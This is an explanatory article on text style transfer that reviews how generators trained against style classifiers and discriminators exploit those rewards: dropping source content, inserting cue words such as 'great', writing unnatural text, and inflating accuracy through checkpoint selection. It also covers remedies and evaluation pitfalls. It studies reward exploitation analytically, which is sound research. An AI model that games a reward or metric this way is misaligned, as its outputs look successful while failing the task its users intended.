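# Exploitation of Style Classifiers Used as Rewards in Text Style Transfer

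## Text style transfer without paired examples, and the classifier as reward

Text style transfer is the natural language processing task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. "Style" is used loosely to include sentiment, formality, politeness, and the diction of a period or profession. Most researchers have no matched before-and-after sentences to train on, so since about 2017 many have instead used a style classifier, a model that gives the probability that a sentence has a certain style, such as positive sentiment. They train the rewriting program, or generator, to produce sentences that the classifier gives a high probability of having the wanted style.

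A generator can get a high probability from the style classifier without doing the task, and several have. This is exploitation, because the outputs raise the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### The task and its data

For sentiment, *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of turning "screen is just the right size" into "screen is too small". The topic is still the size of the screen, but the opinion is reversed. For formality, *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018) pairs "Gotta see both sides of the story" with "You have to consider both sides of the story". Both tasks are called style transfer, but a formal rewrite should assert exactly what the informal sentence asserted, whereas a sentiment rewrite has to contradict its source on one point and agree with it on the rest. "Content"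 therefore means whatever in the sentence is not part of the style.

With enough matched pairs, style transfer would be a kind of translation, and a generator could learn it by raising the probability of the human rewrite. But writers rarely produce the same content in different styles, as the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) points out, so someone has to be paid to write the second version. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) adds that there are many styles to cover and that it is often unclear what defines a given style. Paired data is still scarce. In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn (2026) list paired collections for Shakespearean English, formality, biblical prose, expert versus lay medical text, and detoxified text, but not for sentiment.

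GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus) gives an idea of how much work it takes to collect paired examples. Rao and Tetreault took sentences of 5 to 25 words from the Yahoo Answers forum and sampled 53,000 informal ones from each of two topics, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships. Crowdworkers wrote one formal version of each, and four experts reviewed the rewrites and rejected the poor ones. For the tuning and test sentences, 85 workers with a clean record wrote several versions, giving each sentence four reference texts.

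Unpaired data are much cheaper to collect. They consist of two collections of sentences, one per style, with no sentence matched to its rewrite. For reviews, star ratings can serve as labels. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) counted Yelp restaurant reviews above three stars as positive and those below three as negative, and gave every sentence the label of its review. They admit that this is an oversimplification, since a positive review can also contain neutral sentences. To reduce mislabeling, they dropped reviews of more than ten sentences and sentences of more than fifteen words, which left 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences.

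Li and colleagues later released a split of Yelp and a companion set of Amazon product reviews, and hired crowdworkers to rewrite each test sentence once. These rewrites are used only for scoring, not training. One reference per sentence is little to score against, so *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) added three more crowdworker rewrites for each Yelp test sentence.

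| Dataset | Training sentences | Test sentences | Human rewrites per test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (split by Li and colleagues) | 270,000 positive, 180,000 negative | 500 positive, 500 negative | 1, later 4 |
| Amazon (split by Li and colleagues) | 277,000 positive, 278,000 negative | 500 positive, 500 negative | 1 |
| GYAFC, Entertainment & Music | 52,595 pairs | 1,416 informal, 1,082 formal | 4 |
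| GYAFC, Family & Relationships | 51,967 pairs | 1,332 informal, 1,019 formal | 4 |

Counts for Yelp differ by a few thousand from paper to paper. GYAFC has paired sentences, but researchers studying unpaired training often ignore the pairing and treat the data as two separate sets, about 52,000 formal sentences and 52,000 informal ones, keeping the pairs for evaluation.

### The classifier as reward

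Unpaired data contain a style label for every sentence but no correct rewrite for any given input. The labels are enough to train a style classifier.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, gave the early statement of the idea. Their system writes short sentences from a numerical code with two parts: $c$ specifies the style (positive or negative, past or future tense), and $z$ carries everything else. To make the generator follow $c$, they trained a classifier $q_D$ on labelled text and added this term to the generator's loss:

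$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_D(c \mid \tilde{G}(z,c))\right]$$

Here $\tilde{G}(z,c)$ is the sentence the generator produces from the code. The loss falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the style specified by $c$. The system starts from a code and does not need an existing sentence to rewrite, but it became a standard baseline for systems that rewrite sentences.

Using a classifier as the reward is attractive because labels are easy to collect and can come from separate datasets. Hu and colleagues controlled sentiment and tense together, although no dataset had labels for both. When they trained on 2,837 labelled film-review sentences, 85.1% of the generated sentences had the requested sentiment according to an independent classifier. This fell to 70.7% with 250 labelled sentences, and to 70.1% with no labelled sentences, only a list of 2,700 single words labelled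 for sentiment. The last result suggests that much of a sentiment classifier's signal comes from individual words.

For rewriting, the same idea gives the classifier reward. If $y$ is the generator's output and $s$ is the target style,

$$r(y) = \log P(s \mid y)$$

The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of the target style and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (Liu, Neubig and Wieting, 2020) uses this form. Other papers use the probability itself, which ranks outputs in the same order. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) still does so. It trains a language model to change restaurant reviews from one of five star ratings to another, and the classifier's probability for the requested rating is the largest term of the reward.

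Researchers can freeze the classifier during generator training or co-train it on the generator's outputs. A frozen classifier's parameters don't change, so the generator can run into any of its initial mistakes at any point in training.

Co-training methods update the classifier in opposite ways. Hu and colleagues train it on generated sentences labeled with the requested style. If the generator has found a shortcut for "positive", this update would, if anything, reinforce the classifier's acceptance of it. Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019) do the reverse in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*. They first train their classifier on real sentences, but reason that this alone does not guarantee robust style patterns, so they then train it to separate human-written sentences from generated ones. On some datasets, Liu and colleagues likewise train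 the classifier against the generator, so that it learns to give the generator's outputs a low probability of the target style. On others, they keep it frozen.

A generator picks one discrete word at a time, so the gradient of the classifier's reward cannot pass back through its choices. Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE sample a sentence, score it, and raise or lower the probability of its words according to the score. This works for any reward, but the gradient estimates are noisy, which is why Shen and colleagues avoided it. The alternative is to skip sampling and give the classifier, at each position, an average of all word vectors weighted by the generator's probabilities. The gradient can pass through this average. Hu and colleagues train this way, while Liu and colleagues use it for the classifier reward and REINFORCE for their content and fluency rewards.

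### Style, content and fluency, and how to measure them

A good output has the target style, keeps the content of the source, and reads like something a person would write. Researchers have an automatic measure for each of these qualities.

The usual measure of style is transfer accuracy, the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. Shen and colleagues used a classifier that was 97.4% accurate on real Yelp sentences. Careful evaluators do not reuse the classifier that supplied the reward, though its replacement was often trained on the same sentences. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use one type of network for the reward and another for evaluation, but train both on the same dataset.

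Content has two common measures. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts shared word sequences. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a comparison text, with no sequence counted more often than it appears there. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the comparison text, in which case it shrinks. Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set, and many multiply the result by 100. What the number means depends on the comparison text. Self-BLEU compares the output with its own source sentence, and so measures how much of the source's wording survived. Reference BLEU compares it with a human rewrite. The second needs references and the first does not, which is why only self-BLEU is available as a training signal on unpaired data.

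The other content measure, embedding similarity, tolerates changes of wording. A model turns the source and output sentences into vectors, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, average the vectors of each sentence's words, giving rare words more weight. Liu and colleagues average the vectors of word fragments and add a penalty when source and output differ in length.

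Fluency is the hardest of the three to pin down, and the standard stand-in is perplexity. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability in the light of the words before it. Perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right)$$

for a text of $N$ words. If every word had probability 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values pass for more fluent, but only down to a point. Pang and Gimpel penalise unusually low perplexity as well, because such outputs tend to consist of very common words and phrases that add up to nothing.

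Pang and Gimpel also checked their measures against human judgments. On Yelp outputs, the classifier agreed with people about style 94% of the time. Embedding similarity tracked human ratings of meaning with a rank correlation of 0.79, and perplexity tracked ratings of fluency with a rank correlation of 0.81. On a harder task, moving between Dickens and modern fiction, the figures were 84%, 0.75 and 0.67. These results are good for such simple measures, but they come from four variants of one system and don't guarantee similar agreement for a generator trained directly to raise the measure. Some systems that barely change the source also score well.

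Practice is still similar. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) evaluates large language models on GYAFC with a formality classifier and embedding similarity. Liu and Koehn pair a trained style classifier with BLEU.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward $r(y) = \log P(s \mid y)$ does not depend on the source sentence $x$, so a generator that rewrites its input and one that ignores it get the same reward if they produce the same sentence. Shen and colleagues noticed the equivalent problem in human evaluation. A system that always produced the same grammatical sentence with the right sentiment would do well if judges rated only fluency and sentiment, so they ran a second evaluation in which the judges also saw the source.

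The formula also does not involve the probability of $y$ itself. Bayes' rule makes this plain. For two styles, positive and negative,

$$\frac{P(\text{pos} \mid y)}{P(\text{neg} \mid y)} = \frac{P(y \mid \text{pos})\,P(\text{pos})}{P(y \mid \text{neg})\,P(\text{neg})}$$

An ideal style classifier's output depends only on the ratio of a text's likelihoods under the two styles. A string of words that no reviewer would write can still be a thousand times more likely in a positive review than in a negative one, and the classifier will then label it positive with near certainty. In addition, a real classifier is fitted to real sentences, so its output on gibberish is an untested extrapolation from its training data.

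An invented example illustrates both gaps numerically. Suppose a classifier for positive sentiment adds up word weights, with +4 for "great", −2 for "cold", and 0 for every other word. It converts the sum $u$ into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$. The task is to make the source sentence "the soup was cold" positive.

| Output | Sum of weights | P(positive) | Reward (log P) |
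|---|---|---|---|
| the soup was cold | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| the soup was hot | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| great the soup was cold | +2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| the soup was great | +4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| great great great great | +16 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

"The soup was hot" is arguably the best rewrite in the table because it reverses the source's complaint. Its reward is much lower than that of "great the soup was cold", which only adds a word of praise before the complaint. The word "hot" has no weight because it is praise for soup but not for a dining room in August, and a sum of word weights doesn't account for context.

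The reward does not rule out faithful rewriting, since "the soup was great" also scores well, but many other outputs score as well or better. "The parking was great" gets the same 0.98, for this source and for any other. The bottom row scores highest, but by less than 0.02, so the reward hardly pushes a generator to add the fourth "great". Once the classifier is nearly certain, the reward is almost flat. Which of the many high-scoring sentences a generator settles on then depends on its starting point and on any other terms the researcher has added to the training signal.

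Those other terms can favour the wrong sentence. "Great the soup was cold" contains the whole source in order, and its self-BLEU is $(4/5 \cdot 3/4 \cdot 2/3 \cdot 1/2)^{1/4} \approx 0.67$. "The soup was great" shares no four-word sequence with the source, so its sentence-level self-BLEU is 0.

Real systems fail in the ways the example suggests. It helps to distinguish three kinds of failure, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

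Dropped content is the failure in which the output has the right style and reads well but is about something else. Shen and colleagues compared Hu and colleagues' classifier-guided system on Yelp with their own, in which no sentiment classifier guides the generator directly. The classifier-guided system had higher transfer accuracy, 83.5% against 78.4%, and judges found it more fluent. When the judges also considered the source, the two systems were about equal, with 41.0% successful transfers for the classifier-guided system and 41.5% for the other. Shen and colleagues attributed this to the classifier-guided system's tendency to generate "an entirely new sentence". For example, it turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my husband 's steak was phenomenal", an error that a content measure easily detects.

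Inserted cue words are the opposite case. Nearly all of the source survives, and the score comes from a word or two strongly associated with the target style, as when a generator trained on Yelp put a strongly positive word such as "great" in front of otherwise unchanged sentences. This failure is awkward because legitimate sentiment transfer also works mostly through cue words. Li and colleagues built their system on that observation, picking out phrases that were at least 15 times as frequent in one kind of Yelp sentence as in the other, deleting those that belonged to the source style and generating replacements. Human raters judged 29% of the results on Yelp successful, against 14% for the best earlier system they tested. A classifier that relies on word weights rewards replacing "horrible" with "awesome", which is the task, but it also rewards adding "awesome" and leaving "horrible"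 in place, which is exploitation. People often change sentiment without changing the sentiment word. In the Yelp rewrites that Li and colleagues examined, for example, "don't like" became "like".

The Bayes ratio permits unnatural phrasing, meaning text that has the right associations but that nobody would write, such as, at the extreme, "great great great great". A language model's perplexity is the natural check. It works best when the whole sentence is broken, and is much less useful for detecting a fluent sentence on the wrong topic or one odd word at the start of a normal sentence.

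## Cross-aligned autoencoder: high transfer accuracy with the content lost

Shen and colleagues train their cross-aligned autoencoder without any score from a sentiment classifier. The model still loses the content of many sentences, and it loses the most at the point in training when its transfer accuracy is highest.

### How the model works

An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses an input into a vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that vector. Here the encoder $E$ starts from a vector $y$ for the sentence's own style, reads the sentence word by word, and ends with a content vector $z$. The decoder, or generator, $G$ starts from a style vector and $z$ and writes a sentence word by word. If $z$ holds everything about the sentence except its style, giving the decoder the other style vector should produce the same content in the other style.

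The first training signal is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder, given a sentence's own style, assigns high probability to that same sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{x_1}\left[-\log p_G(x_1 \mid y_1, E(x_1, y_1))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x_2}\left[-\log p_G(x_2 \mid y_2, E(x_2, y_2))\right]$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two styles. This loss doesn't involve transferred sentences, so an encoder and decoder that minimised it alone could store the whole sentence in $z$, including its sentiment, and ignore $y$.

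Transferred sentences need a signal of their own. Shen and colleagues require that negative sentences transferred to positive should, as a population, look like real positive sentences, and the same in the other direction. Two further networks, the discriminators, enforce this. The discriminator $D_1$ reads sequences of the decoder's hidden states, the internal vectors that the decoder updates after each word and uses to choose the next. Some of these sequences ($h_1$) arise while the decoder reconstructs a real sentence of style 1 and receives that sentence's actual words as it goes. The others ($\tilde h_2$) arise while it renders a style-2 sentence in style 1 and receives its own previous output. For a batch of $k$ sentences of each kind, the loss of $D_1$ is

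$$\mathcal{L}_{adv_1} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log D_1(h_1^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\left(1 - D_1(\tilde h_2^{(i)})\right)$$

and $D_2$ has the mirror-image loss for style 2. Each discriminator learns to lower its own loss, while the encoder and decoder learn to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{rec} - \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{adv_1} + \mathcal{L}_{adv_2})$, with $\lambda = 1$, and so gain when the discriminators do badly. When it transfers a sentence, the decoder feeds itself the same kind of weighted word average that Hu and colleagues use, sharpened until almost all the weight is on one word.

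When Shen and colleagues used a single discriminator to compare only the content vectors of the two styles, 48.3% of outputs had the target sentiment according to their classifier. Comparing whole sequences of hidden states, as the cross-aligned version does, raised this to 78.4%.

### What the discriminators do not compare

A classifier reward on finished text depends on whether a sentence looks more positive than negative. $D_1$ is instead trained to distinguish hidden-state sequences produced by reconstructing real positive sentences from those produced by transferring negative ones. It keeps learning as the generator changes, so the generator cannot rely for long on one fixed mistake. It should also penalise some outputs that a sentiment classifier rewards. For example, a classifier that sums word weights scores "Great the soup was cold" as strongly positive, but real positive reviews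 rarely look like that.

But $D_1$ has the same main flaw as the classifier reward. It does not take the source sentence as input, so it cannot detect when a complaint about soup has become praise for a waiter. No term in the cross-aligned autoencoder's loss compares a transferred sentence with its source. The model is meant to preserve content by using the same decoder, with the same $z$, for both styles.

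An invented example shows how that hope can fail. Suppose every review is about either the soup or the waiter, equally often in both styles, and $z$ can only be 0 or 1.

| Content vector | Decoder, positive style | Decoder, negative style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the soup was great | the waiter was rude |
| 1 | the waiter was kind | the soup was cold |

Suppose half the reviews in each style are about soup and half are about waiters. The encoder knows the style of its input, so it can learn to use code 0 for praise of soup and complaints about waiters, and code 1 for complaints about soup and praise of waiters. The decoder also knows the style, so reconstruction is perfect. But when complaints are transferred to the positive style, "the soup was cold" always becomes "the waiter was kind". The discriminators can't distinguish the transferred reviews from real positive ones, because half of them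 praise soup and half praise waiters in both cases.

Shen and colleagues described a version of this ambiguity in their own analysis. If content follows a spherical Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that looks the same from every direction, and style is a rotation of that cloud, no amount of unpaired data can reveal the rotation. They also proved that the ambiguity disappears when the cloud is a mixture of differently shaped Gaussians and the styles are invertible affine transformations of it. Likewise, if 70% of reviews in both styles in the soup example were about soup, the swap would produce too much praise for waiters and $D_1$ could detect it. An uneven distribution of content therefore helps, and another of their experiments supports this. They replaced every word in one set of review sentences with a code word and trained the model to decipher it from unpaired text. The model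 reached a BLEU of 57.4 against the true sentences, compared with 7.2 for the variant that compared only content vectors and 97.2 for a translation model trained on pairs.

In the cipher task, both collections have the same distribution of content because both are samples of the same reviews. In sentiment data, the distributions may differ. If people complain about waiting times more often than they praise them, a generator that faithfully turned every complaint into praise would write about waiting times more often than real positive reviews do. The discriminators would then push it to change the subject. It is hard to say how strong this push is on Yelp, but it comes from the objective and would remain even with perfect discriminators.

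### Accuracy and similarity during training

Pang and Gimpel retrained this model on the same Yelp data and evaluated its outputs every half epoch (half a pass through the training sentences). They measured accuracy with a separate classifier that was not used in training. They illustrated the trend with one complaint, "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word", which the model was supposed to make positive.

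| Training time | Output for the complaint about the host | Transfer accuracy | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 epochs | "the food is the best and the food is the ." | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3.3 epochs | "the owner that went to to the table and made a smile." | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 7.5 epochs | "the host that walked through to the table and are quite perfect!" | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The sentences are single examples, but they fit the accuracy and similarity figures well, which are averages over all outputs. After half an epoch, the decoder has learned what positive reviews tend to contain but very little about how to use the content vector, so it produces praise for food that could have come from any source sentence. The output in the last row mentions the host and the table again and is a clumsy attempt at the task.

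Someone who saved a checkpoint of the model at each of these points and kept the one with the highest accuracy would choose the first row. They could then report 87%, well above the 78.4% that Shen and colleagues reported, for a system that no longer rewrites its input. The exploitation would come from selecting the checkpoint by accuracy, not from training, because the generator never received the evaluation classifier's score. Choosing among perhaps fifteen checkpoints is weak optimisation, but it is enough because at least one of them is always degenerate.

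Choosing by similarity alone has the opposite problem, because it picks the last row, where more than four in ten outputs still have the wrong sentiment. Pang and Gimpel write that papers rarely discuss when to stop training, and that this model tends to converge to a point with poor accuracy. Their combined score, fitted to human preferences, is zero for the first and last rows and positive only for the middle one.

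The similarity column also needs a baseline, because even two random restaurant reviews share much of their vocabulary and so have a similarity far from 0. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) estimated this baseline for its own measure of content preservation by randomly pairing sentences from positive reviews with sentences from negative ones, and got 0.863 for reviews and 0.609 when it did the same with titles of papers and news articles. Pang and Gimpel's measure has a different scale, so these baselines do not apply to it, but a similarity of 0.65 does not mean that 65% of the meaning was preserved, and it may be close to the score of an unrelated review.

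The weight on the discriminators' loss, like training time, moves the model along this trade-off. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) trained the cross-aligned autoencoder at five weights from 0.01 to 5 and ran similar sweeps on two other systems. In all three, content preservation and naturalness fell as the change in style grew, and naturalness fell most sharply for the cross-aligned autoencoder. One reviewer would not recommend a place until management improved its "friendliness and communication with residents." At a weight of 0.5, the autoencoder's positive version was "would highly recommend management on duty and staff on business." Mir and colleagues conclude that a single accuracy figure is little help in judging a system, because the same system could have scored very differently at another setting. They recommend comparing systems along their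 whole trade-off curves.

### Adding losses that protect content

To remedy this, Pang and Gimpel added four terms to the training objective. The cycle loss penalises the model when transferring a sentence to the other style and back fails to recover the original. The paraphrase loss trains the model to rewrite sentences without changing their style, using 90,000 paraphrase pairs from an existing collection. The language-model loss pulls the decoder's choice of each next word towards that of a fixed language model of the target style. The fourth term comes from a second pair of discriminators, which take shorter stretches of hidden states as input (one to three steps instead of three to five) and use a different loss meant to keep gradients useful even when the discriminators outperform the generator. Pang and Gimpel added this pair to counter mode collapse, in which a generator produces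 the same few outputs for many inputs.

They compared the variants at checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy, so that no variant could appear to preserve content better by transferring less. They call the original model M0.

| Model | Terms added to M0 | Accuracy | Similarity | Perplexity | Accuracy at similarity of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | none | 0.818 | 0.719 | 37.3 | 0.591 |
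| M2 | cycle | 0.813 | 0.770 | 36.4 | 0.795 |
| M6 | cycle, second discriminators | 0.805 | 0.817 | 43.3 | 0.834 |
| M7 | cycle, second discriminators, paraphrase, language model | 0.818 | 0.805 | 29.0 | 0.830 |

The last column shows the improvement most clearly. At a similarity of about 0.80, the original model's accuracy falls so far that four in ten outputs keep the wrong sentiment, compared with fewer than two in ten for M6 and M7. The cycle loss alone accounts for most of this improvement. It plausibly helps with outputs like "the food is the best", because the complaint about the host can't be recovered from that sentence. It would not catch the invented swap of soup and waiters, because transferring the sentence back undoes the swap exactly.

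The paraphrase loss has little effect. Adding it alone to M0 raises similarity from 0.719 to 0.734, and its effect is mixed when combined with the cycle loss. The language-model loss mainly lowers perplexity, from 36.4 to 28.4 when Pang and Gimpel added it to M2. How much this matters depends on how well perplexity measures fluency. Pang and Gimpel found that it tracked fluency ratings well on Yelp, but Mir and colleagues, who asked raters whether the source or the output was more natural, found no significant correlation between perplexity and the raters' judgments. On the Dickens and modern fiction data, M0 had the lowest perplexity of all the variants (22.3) because it strung together very common words. For example, it turned "it was a most extraordinary circumstance" into "it was a little deal of the world". M0 never reached a similarity of 0.75 at any point in training on this data.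 This fits the argument about unequal content, since Pang and Gimpel note that the two literary collections differ systematically in subject matter.

Annotators also compared outputs from M0 and M7 side by side, with the source sentence in view.

| Question (Yelp) | M0 better | M7 better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the content | 2.5% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| More fluent | 4.6% | 39.4% | 56.1% |
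| Reflects the target style | 9.6% | 14.7% | 75.8% |

The content results are lopsided enough to show that M7 keeps more of the source than M0 does. In a typical pair, the source was "i got my car back and was extremely unhappy." M0 wrote "i got my favorite loves and was delicious", and M7 wrote "i got my car back and was very happy". But the question was comparative, and a tie can mean that both outputs kept the content or that both lost it. M7 still makes substantive errors, such as turning "i declined on their offer, but appreciated the gesture!" into "i paid for the refund, and explained the frustration!"

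The style row supports much less. Pang and Gimpel picked checkpoints at which both models had an accuracy of 0.818, so many ties are expected. The ties therefore do not show that the added losses leave style unharmed, and a five-point gap with three quarters of the pairs tied is too small to show that M7 is better at style. The annotators' judgments mostly confirm that the classifier's accuracy meant about the same thing for both models, as a fair comparison of content required.

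Word overlap with human rewrites is a check on content that does not depend on embeddings. M0 had a reference BLEU of 4.9 at an accuracy of 0.818, and one M6 checkpoint had 22.3 at 0.804, though returning the source unchanged scores higher still. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) reports a similarly low reference BLEU of 6.8 for outputs of Shen and colleagues' original model, at 72% accuracy. In the same comparison, Hu and colleagues' system, which does train against a sentiment classifier, had a BLEU of 20.6 at 85% accuracy. This overlap is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' description of Hu and colleagues' system as writing entirely new sentences, although its perplexity of 232, against 53 for the cross-aligned autoencoder, suggests that its sentences were often broken. At least on these outputs, the cross-aligned autoencoder lost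 content even though it was not trained against a classifier.

### Is the content vector free of style?

In Pang and Gimpel's measurements, similarity rises as accuracy falls, plausibly because $z$ carries more of the sentence, including its sentiment, as reconstruction improves. The decoder would then tend to reproduce that sentiment whatever style vector it receives. The low accuracy of the variant that compared only content vectors also suggests that $z$ carries sentiment, because a decoder given a style-free $z$ could take sentiment only from the style vector.

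Subramanian and colleagues tested a related model, an autoencoder with a discriminator trained to predict the input's sentiment from the encoder's output. The encoder was trained to make that prediction fail. They trained the model with different weights on this adversarial term, then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier from scratch on its outputs, using the same architecture as the discriminator.

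| Weight of the adversarial term | Discriminator's accuracy during training | New classifier's accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the encoder has removed almost all trace of sentiment according to its own discriminator, but the new classifier still recovers it 85.2% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a classifier that reads the sentences. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular discriminator, which is much easier than removing the information. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a classifier that succeeds proves the vector contains sentiment, but one that fails doesn't prove the sentiment is gone, because it may just be too weak to find it.

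Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found the same pattern on a different problem. They trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, and used an adversary to remove signs of the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the adversary ended near 50% in every setting. But a new network with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same encoded tweets, reached 56.0% to 63.1%. Without adversarial training, such a network reached 59.4% to 71.5%, so the training removed some of the information, though for age accuracy fell only from 59.4% to 57.3%.

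Larger adversaries, heavier weights and groups of up to five adversaries all helped close the gap between the adversary and the new network in some settings, but no method worked across all of them or removed the information completely. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task at all. Overfitting does not explain the gap, since the new network also succeeded on the adversary's own training data and did slightly better on tweets that no network had seen (59.7% against 56.0% for race with the sentiment task). A likelier reason is that the adversary has to follow an encoder that keeps changing, while the new network can train on a fixed encoder for as long as it needs. This experiment tested for race in tweets rather than sentiment in reviews, and much less information leaked than in the Yelp experiment. Still, both experiments show that a discriminator at chance level is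 poor evidence that the encoder has removed the attribute the discriminator was trained to detect.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for style transfer. Subramanian and colleagues think it matters little, because the decoder only has to overwrite the old sentiment with the new one. They dropped the adversarial term and trained the model on sentence pairs it generated itself through back-translation. Putting the term back lowered accuracy on the standard Yelp test from 80% to 78% and reference BLEU from 25.8 to 25.1.

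Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposing Textual Information For Style Transfer*, reply that separation is a matter of degree and depends on the architecture. They extended Hu and colleagues' model in several ways, retrained each version four times, and trained a new classifier on the content vectors each time. Versions whose vectors revealed less about sentiment tended to have higher reference BLEU. But the classifier always did better than chance, which they attribute partly to language itself. "Delicious" conveys both praise and the topic of food, so removing all the sentiment would remove some of the topic.

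Their evidence that separation caused the improvement is weaker than the correlation suggests. The best versions, which they call shifted autoencoders, have an extra loss that feeds the generated sentence back into the encoder and rewards a content vector close to the source's. This loss could raise BLEU by preserving content, whether or not it removes style, but it doesn't guarantee that content survives. After 12 epochs the content vectors of source and output were equal, yet one of these models turned "love the afternoon - tea at the phoenician" into "dumb the afternoon - tea at the rabbit". The encoder computes both vectors and is trained by this loss, so it can make them match even when the sentences differ in content.

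## Style Transformer: why fooling a discriminator makes sentences less fluent

The cross-aligned autoencoder has to fit each source sentence into a single vector. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019) removed that bottleneck in *Style Transformer*. Their generator is a Transformer, a network whose decoder can use every word of the source while it writes, and it takes the wanted style as an extra input. They don't try to separate style from content. On Yelp, two versions of the model reach a reference BLEU of 17.1 and 20.3, against 4.3 for the cross-aligned autoencoder.

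Style Transformer still learns style by fooling a discriminator, and this also makes its sentences less fluent. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) retrained it in *Rethinking Style Transformer with Energy-based Interpretation* and found its outputs far less fluent than the input sentences. They argue that fooling a style discriminator necessarily pushes sentences away from ordinary text, and part of that argument holds up.

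### Three losses and a discriminator

Let $x$ be a source sentence in the style src, and let $y$ be the generator's output when it receives $x$ and the target style tgt. The generator learns from three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{self} = -\log p(x \mid x, \text{src}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cycle} = -\log p(x \mid y, \text{src}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{style} = -\log D(y, \text{tgt})$$

The self-reconstruction loss works like the cross-aligned autoencoder's reconstruction loss, and the cycle loss works like the one Pang and Gimpel added to that model. In the style loss, $D(y,\text{tgt})$ is the discriminator's probability that $y$ has the target style. The gradient reaches the generator through the same weighted word averages that Hu and colleagues use.

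The discriminator continues to train alongside the generator. It takes a sentence and a proposed style as input and predicts whether the sentence has that style.

| Sentence | Claimed style | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Its own | True |
| The generator's reconstruction of a real sentence | Its own | True |
| Real | The other style | False |
| The generator's transferred sentence | The target style | False |

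Another version drops the claimed style and sorts sentences into one class per style, plus a class for transferred sentences. Dai and colleagues retrained both versions with parts removed. These are the Yelp results for the version with claimed styles:

| Change to training | Accuracy | Reference BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 17.1 | 78 |
| No self-reconstruction loss | 50.0% | 0 | not given |
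| No cycle loss | 94.2% | 8.6 | 56 |
| No style loss | 3.3% | 22.9 | 11 |
| No reconstructions among the discriminator's examples | 46.3% | 21.6 | 34 |

Without the self-reconstruction loss, the model writes a single word whatever the input. It copies the source when trained without the style loss, since copying fully minimizes the other two losses. Style training therefore raises perplexity from 11 to 78, although the cycle loss accounts for some of that rise.

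The last row shows how easily a discriminator can learn to detect something other than style. When its training data contains no reconstructions, every true example is a human-written sentence. The discriminator can then probably reject transferred sentences by traces of machine generation, regardless of their style, so the generator learns little about style from it.

Dai and colleagues also had people compare the version with a class for transferred sentences against the systems of Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, using 100 source sentences from each of two datasets. On Yelp, raters preferred Style Transformer for fluency 41.4% of the time, against 17.7% for Hu and colleagues' system and 21.4% for Li and colleagues'. It also led on style (48.6%) and content (36.8%). On film reviews, its lead in fluency was smaller, 31.5% against 22.0% and 25.0%, and Hu and colleagues' system tied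 with it on style. Raters judged its sentences more fluent than those of the other two systems, but this doesn't show how they compare with real text.

### How much fluency it loses

Cho and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a pretrained language model, after training it further on sentences in the target style. They also measured the share of outputs that a grammatical acceptability classifier accepted.

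| Data | Source perplexity | Style Transformer perplexity | Source accepted | Style Transformer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC, Entertainment & Music | 79 | 233 | 88.0% | 45.6% |
| GYAFC, Family & Relationships | 52 | 167 | 90.5% | 45.4% |
| Amazon | 40 | 528 | 86.1% | 21.8% |
| Yelp | 55 | 164 | 89.6% | 37.1% |

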